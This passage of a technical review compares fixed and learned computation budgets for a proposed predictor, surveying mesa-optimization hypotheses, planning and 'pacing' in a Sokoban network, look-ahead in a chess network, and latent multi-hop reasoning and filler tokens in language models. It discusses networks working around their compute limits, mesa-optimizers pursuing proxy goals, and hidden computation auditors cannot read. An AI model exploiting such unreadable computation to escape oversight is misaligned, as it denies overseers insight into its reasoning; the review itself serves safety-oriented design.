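With ten kinds of problem, the best approach is for training to prepare every response in advance, but with a thousand, it is to build as much run-time search as possible. Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's limited computation caps x. If a fixed budget limits x to 4, the best result for a thousand kinds of problem drops from 10 bits to 4.6, which is still better than the result without search. A general-purpose predictor resembles the case with many kinds of problem, because it has to answer questions about almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues also say that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

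They expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, because it pushes training to prepare useful heuristics beforehand. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A fixed budget has a weaker influence because it doesn't penalize steps below the limit. On this reasoning, a ponder cost would discourage internal search more than a large fixed budget does.

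Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because, if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favours one that pursues a quicker-to-compute substitute for the intended goal. They compare this to human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain. In a predictor, how confident a source sounds might be a quick substitute for the truth.

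Memory weakens any limit on computation, because a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish its work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect memory to favour mesa-optimizers. This is another reason to be careful with scaffolds that feed answers back into later queries.

They also suggest writing the search by hand and learning only the objective. The more searching the program does, the less a network gains by learning to search. This supports placing the stopping rule and the search over explanations in the scaffold, as long as the hand-written search leaves the network little to improve on. These are all hypotheses from 2019, and the paper reports no experiments that test them.

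### Learned allocation under a hard cap

A network that learns when to stop but can never exceed K steps falls between a strictly fixed budget and free allocation. *AdaLoop* (2026) is a recent example, an audio model whose halting unit takes both the question and the current state as input and can allow at most eight passes. The model is meant to learn, for instance, that identifying a language takes fewer passes than comparing two pitches.

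The freezing construction lets a network with a fixed budget of K give any harmful answer the capped network can, provided the fixed network has room for a few extra units per step. If fixing the budget makes a predictor safer, the benefit has to come from something other than a limit on which answers are possible.

| | Fixed at K steps | Learned halting, capped at K |
|---|---|---|
| Most computation on one query | K steps | K steps |
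| Computation on an easy query | K steps | Often much less |
| Running time reveals something about the query | No | Yes |
| Stopping point | Hidden in the state, if there is one | On record |
| Training penalty for unnecessary steps | None | Ponder cost, if the designer adds one |

Which column is safer depends on the threat. A designer has reason to prefer the fixed budget if the worry is leaking information through response times or rewarding a network for managing its own computation, and reason to prefer the cap if the worry is spare computation or not being able to see when the network settled. The designer could also run the capped network and hold back each answer until K steps' worth of time has passed, which would stop the leak to users and keep the savings.

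The capped design can be slightly more accurate for the same average computation. On 2,400 mathematics questions, the halting unit in *RecurTrace* answered 1,366 correctly, against 1,313 for the best fixed number of loops at a matched average depth, a gain of 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.6). The unit learned to imitate stopping decisions calculated from the network's own results, so this gain needed no reward for effects in the world.

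Learned halting is also harder to train. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) notes that halting units trained with the rest of a network are known to collapse to degenerate depths, and need careful tuning of whatever discourages extra steps. The paper instead trains one looped network at random depths, so that it gives useful answers after any number of steps from one to eight. An operator can then choose the depth for each request. The network has no halting unit, but this training doesn't prevent it from learning to stop changing its answer before the last step.

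## Evidence from inside networks that run on a fixed budget

Researchers have found plans, look-ahead and unwritten reasoning inside networks that do the same amount of computation on every input. There is much less evidence that such networks choose their computations by what those computations are worth. The best candidate is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and walks in circles when its plan is poor, which gives it more time to compute.

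Some of these networks learned from reward and others from prediction, which affects how far the findings carry over to a non-agentic predictor.

| Network | Task | Fixed amount | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Sokoban | 9 layers per move | Reward |
| Leela's policy network | Chess | 15 layers per position | Prediction of a search program's choices |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | Text | One pass per token | Prediction |
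| Claude and Gemini | Text | One pass per token | Prediction, then reward |

### Pacing in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a network called DRC for such problems. Its layers keep an internal state from one move to the next, and the whole stack runs a set number of times, or ticks, before each move. The network has no built-in planning procedure, so any planning had to be learned through reinforcement learning.

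In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a version with three layers and three ticks, so nine layers of computation precede every move. The network lost 0.1 points of reward per move and gained 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

The trained network sometimes paces, walking away from a square and coming back without touching a box. This lowers its reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves.

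Pacing can still be worthwhile. Stepping left and back lowers the score by 0.2 points but gives the network 18 more layers of computation. Finishing the level earns 10 points, so the detour breaks even if it raises the chance of finishing by two percentage points.

To find out whether the network uses the time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to predict which way each box would move from each square. They treated these predictions as the network's plan and scored it from 0 to 100 using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed moves and false alarms. At the start of a cycle the plan scored 51, compared with 68 at the same point in levels where the network wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them.

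The faster improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a poor plan has more room to improve. Three interventions make a better case:

- **Forced waiting.** The researchers made the network stand still for six steps at the start of a level. About 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- **Substitution.** When a cycle was about to begin, they replaced it with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more.
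- **Cheaper waiting.** They retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that cost less than a move. The cheaper they made it, the more the network stood still, while the total time spent on cycles stayed about the same.

The third result is hard to explain if the cycles are mistakes. Some probably are, since a few remained in every test.

### How the network gets around its budget

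The network runs nine layers for every move, regardless of the level's difficulty. But its internal state carries over from one move to the next, so a harmless move gives it nine more layers of computation on the same plan. Of the ways a network can still learn to control its compute under a fixed budget, this one is the easiest to observe, because the player visibly walks in a circle.

Pacing depended on memory between calls, an output that triggers another call without doing damage, and training that rewards the eventual result. The Scientist AI design excludes the memory and the reward, although a scaffold could restore them.

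Pacing also comes closest to passing the tests for metalevel control. It starts when the plan is poor and mostly stops when the network has already had time to compute, which suggests something in the internal state tracks whether the plan is ready. But the experiments changed how much time the network had, and didn't isolate that internal quantity or alter it alone. A crude cue, such as a gap in the route between a box and a target, could produce the same behaviour without the network estimating how much another tick would help. Ruling this out would require levels designed to make the cue misleading.

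### The plan inside the Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in showing that the plan controls the moves. They trained a DRC network of the same depth by reinforcement learning for 250 million moves. For each square, their probes decoded the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

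The researchers then edited the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the network normally takes the short one. They added two patterns to the network's internal state: the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route.

The player took the long route in 90–99% of cases and a box took it in 56–81%, depending on which layer the researchers edited. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 28–34% of cases for the player and 4–32% for a box. The levels were simple, and the researchers made 200 of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade designs. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49% of attempts. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any one, the figure was 82%.

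Giving the network more time also improved its plan. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the network ran 15 extra ticks and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its plan became readable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network holds several grids of numbers, or channels, for each direction of movement. A high number on a square means that a box there will go that way. The plan forms as follows:

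1. The input layers mark a few squares beside each box and each target.
2. Each tick lengthens these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test whether these channels matter, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing this memory in the 59 channels that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the route channels cut the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels explains only part of the difference.

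The network therefore builds its plan over several moves, which a predictor without memory between queries could not do. Such a predictor might still plan within a single query. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a plain stack of layers with no loop.

These papers disagree about whether the network searches. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it did not, because they found no sign that it represented several plans at once or assigned each a value. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled a parallel search from both ends. The 2025 analysis supports Bush and colleagues on the presence of several plans at once. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the competing channels left both active.

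The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs from the training reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, but the channel values don't reflect a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet first. If the conclusion is right, a network trained on reward developed an internal optimizer despite having a fixed nine layers per move.

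The network's planning is still not metalevel control. Every tick applies the same operations to every square and lengthens all the routes at once, so the network doesn't choose which route gets more work. The numbers in the channels rank moves in the game, and the network uses them to choose its next move. Pacing is the only way it seems to adjust how much planning it does.

### Look-ahead in one pass of a chess network

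The Sokoban network was trained with reward, which directly encouraged planning. The training of the chess program Leela Chess Zero is closer to prediction. Its policy network receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Normally a search program uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), Leela plays games against itself with the search running, and the policy network learns to predict what share of the search went to each move.

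*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies a single pass through the policy network's 15 layers. In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to the square g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, h4 should matter before any piece has moved there.

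This can be tested because the network keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used activation patching, replacing one square's state with its state from a slightly altered position. Replacing the state of the third move's destination, h4 in the example, had a large effect in the middle layers. On average, the effect was enough to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square would have lowered it only to 37%.

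They also found a connection, one of 4,096 numbers in an attention pattern, that carries information from the later move's square to the earlier one's. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or below. Setting the other 4,095 to zero did much less. A probe could also read the third move from the network's state with 92% accuracy.

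The puzzles were atypical positions. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 out of 900,000, choosing ones that the full network solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of them, Black's reply landed on the square White had just moved to, compared with 47% in the original collection. The results were weaker in the other 17%. The study shows that the network can look ahead but doesn't establish how often it does.

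Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later confirmed the finding and traced the effect to the fifth move and faintly to the seventh, counting each side's moves separately. But the mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The connection Jenner and colleagues found was important when Black captured on the square of White's first move, and much less important in other puzzles. In two types of three-move puzzle, no single attention head had a strong effect.

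Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it represented both. The 2024 study didn't cover alternative lines.

This result is relevant to predictors because Leela's network learned to imitate the output of a search, and the most efficient way to do so apparently included some look-ahead inside the network. A general predictor also has to forecast what planners, such as chess players and ferry operators, will do. It would therefore have a reason to compute plans even if it were trained on fixed data, though the plans it computes for a forecast may be those of the planners rather than its own.

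None of these experiments shows that the network estimates whether to look further ahead. The causal tests are strong, but they concern future chess moves, and a network that always traced a few forcing lines to the same depth would also pass them.

### Right answers that later layers overrule

Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest that Leela often doesn't keep a good move after finding it, whereas a network that had learned to freeze its answer would. They used the logit lens, a method that passes the internal state after each layer through the network's final output stage, to see which move the network would have chosen at that point.

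On many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle or late layer but a wrong one first at the end. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters that gave 23,601 solved ones. The look-ahead mechanism still worked on the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection made the right move less likely, as before.

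The last layers appear to favour safe play too strongly. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal state near the end of the pass so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

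Stopping every pass early would make the network play worse overall. In a tournament between versions that played each layer's preferred moves, the network was rated 1,670 after fourteen layers and 2,268 after all fifteen. The final layer changes some right answers to wrong ones but corrects many wrong ones, so a useful halting mechanism would have to distinguish between these cases.

There is little sign of one. The network's ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with its final ranking until the last few layers. At any given layer, the network was more likely to be right on easier puzzles, but its preferences kept changing. Some of this change may come from the measurement, because the logit lens applies an output stage made for finished states to unfinished ones. The causal experiments also covered only one Leela network, although the researchers found forgotten puzzles in several.

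### Whether language models use more layers on harder inputs

A language model could adjust its computation within a pass by settling its predictions for easy tokens in early layers and refining those for hard tokens up to the last layer. A model's effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to an answer.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found some evidence that effective depth does not grow with problem difficulty. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reported a similar result for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth was about the same for everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and competition mathematics.

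It was also no greater in versions of these models that had learned to write long chains of reasoning. These versions seem to do their additional computation by producing more tokens, while processing each token much as before. The study relied on the logit lens and on comparing the direction of each layer's update with the state it changes, and it calls for better-validated measures.

Those comparisons used benchmarks that differ in much more than difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly by testing GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on a single relational reasoning task. The results depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Models that had to keep their general language ability did not reach a plausible answer sooner on easier questions, though they began combining information in earlier layers. Models with fewer constraints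 reached plausible answers sooner on easy questions and used more layers overall to combine information.

Prediction training can therefore produce some adaptive depth when it concentrates on one task. This is weak evidence that the network controls its depth, because any network that works through steps in order will reach the answer to a two-step question earlier than the answer to a five-step one.

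*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) used an external procedure to skip some of a language model's layers and repeat others. Easy inputs often needed only a short sequence of layers. On harder inputs, successful sequences were more likely to differ from the ordinary pass, and accuracy rose with the number of layers run. Luck may explain part of this, because trying many sequences gives the model many chances to answer each question correctly. The rest suggests that layers could be allocated better than they are in the ordinary pass.

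### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of planning in a large language model. The researchers traced internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Features for possible last words were already active before the model began the second line. In one couplet the planned word was "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

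The model does this work in the pass at the end of the first line, and later passes use the result. It plans several words ahead with a fixed amount of computation per token. The experiment does not address whether the model uses more of that computation when a rhyme is hard to find. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompts on which researchers derived them, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from both prediction and reward, so the result doesn't show which produced the planning.

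### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also measure what happens inside a pass by forbidding written reasoning and seeing which questions a model can still answer. For example, "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on separate invented facts, whose combinations the models could not have memorized. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Models can therefore do some two-step reasoning internally, but this depends on how they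 learned the facts.

Newer models do better on natural facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) required models to immediately answer questions designed to make guessing and memorization difficult. Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
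|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9% at its best setting. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning by starting the model's answer for it and counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but the service may occasionally have hidden some.

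Steps that depend on each other are much harder for a model than steps it can take in parallel. Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. It failed all 128 attempts to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The second question's arithmetic is no harder, but the model has to finish it before it can look up the element.

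Recalling the facts seems to be part of what makes multi-hop questions difficult. When Greenblatt's prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. A predictor with a fixed budget may therefore lose less accuracy if a scaffold retrieves the facts first.

These abilities have been growing. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 3.5 minutes, again without writing anything. This time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are the model's own estimates, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. Each generation of models can do more hidden work in a single pass, even though the budget looks the same from outside.

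### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens are an unusually pure example of a fixed budget because the operator picks the sequence, every question gets the same one, and the tokens carry no information about the answer. Early tests found that commercial models gained nothing from filler, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains across several tasks, models and kinds of filler. Accuracy rose with filler length, then levelled off, and fell when the filler became very long.

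Filler tokens, like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs, add no consecutive layers. This is consistent with the failure on four-hop questions, where each step depends on the one before, but it doesn't fully explain the improvement on two- and three-hop questions.

Extra computation may not fully explain the gain from filler tokens either. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some filler tokens helped more than others, and that the best ones varied by model. Inserting tokens also shifts positions and changes attention patterns, so the paper does not attribute the gain to extra computation alone. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question worked about as well as filler, which is consistent with several explanations.

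More importantly for a predictor, an auditor can learn nothing about its reasoning from a row of dots, whereas a written chain of reasoning can at least be read, though it may mislead. An operator who pads every query to the same length would make the amount of computation uniform, but could also give the model more room for computation that nobody can read.

It is not known whether the model decides what to compute at positions whose content never changes. It has to do something useful there. It might use different positions for different parts of the problem, or it could equally repeat the same recall several times and combine the results. An accuracy gain doesn't show which of these is happening, and the 2026 study of invisible reasoning describes the algorithm as unclear.

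### Networks trained to approximate a posterior

The networks closest to Scientist AI are those trained to match a Bayesian posterior, such as the prior-data fitted networks that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers draw many artificial datasets from a chosen prior and train a transformer to predict missing values. The best possible answer is the posterior prediction, which the trained network approximates in one pass. The Sokoban, chess and language studies examined networks trained differently, so their results apply to Scientist AI only by analogy.

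In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can fit a linear regression to examples in their input while making a prediction, and so optimize an objective within a single forward pass. Under standard assumptions about the noise and the prior, a similar procedure gives the posterior mean. The 2025 Sokoban paper accepts the comparison with mesa-optimization but says that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. Fitting a regression also doesn't require metalevel control, since a network could perform one round of fitting in each layer and stop after the last one.

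Posterior networks would be good subjects for the tests of metalevel control, because researchers can calculate the right answer. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds, and lands heads three times. The posterior probability that it is two-headed is 8/9, or about 0.889. If a network's answers after three successive layers were 0.70, 0.86 and 0.89, the second layer removed 0.16 of the error and the third about 0.03. If researchers measured these gains across thousands of harder problems, they could apply the tests directly.
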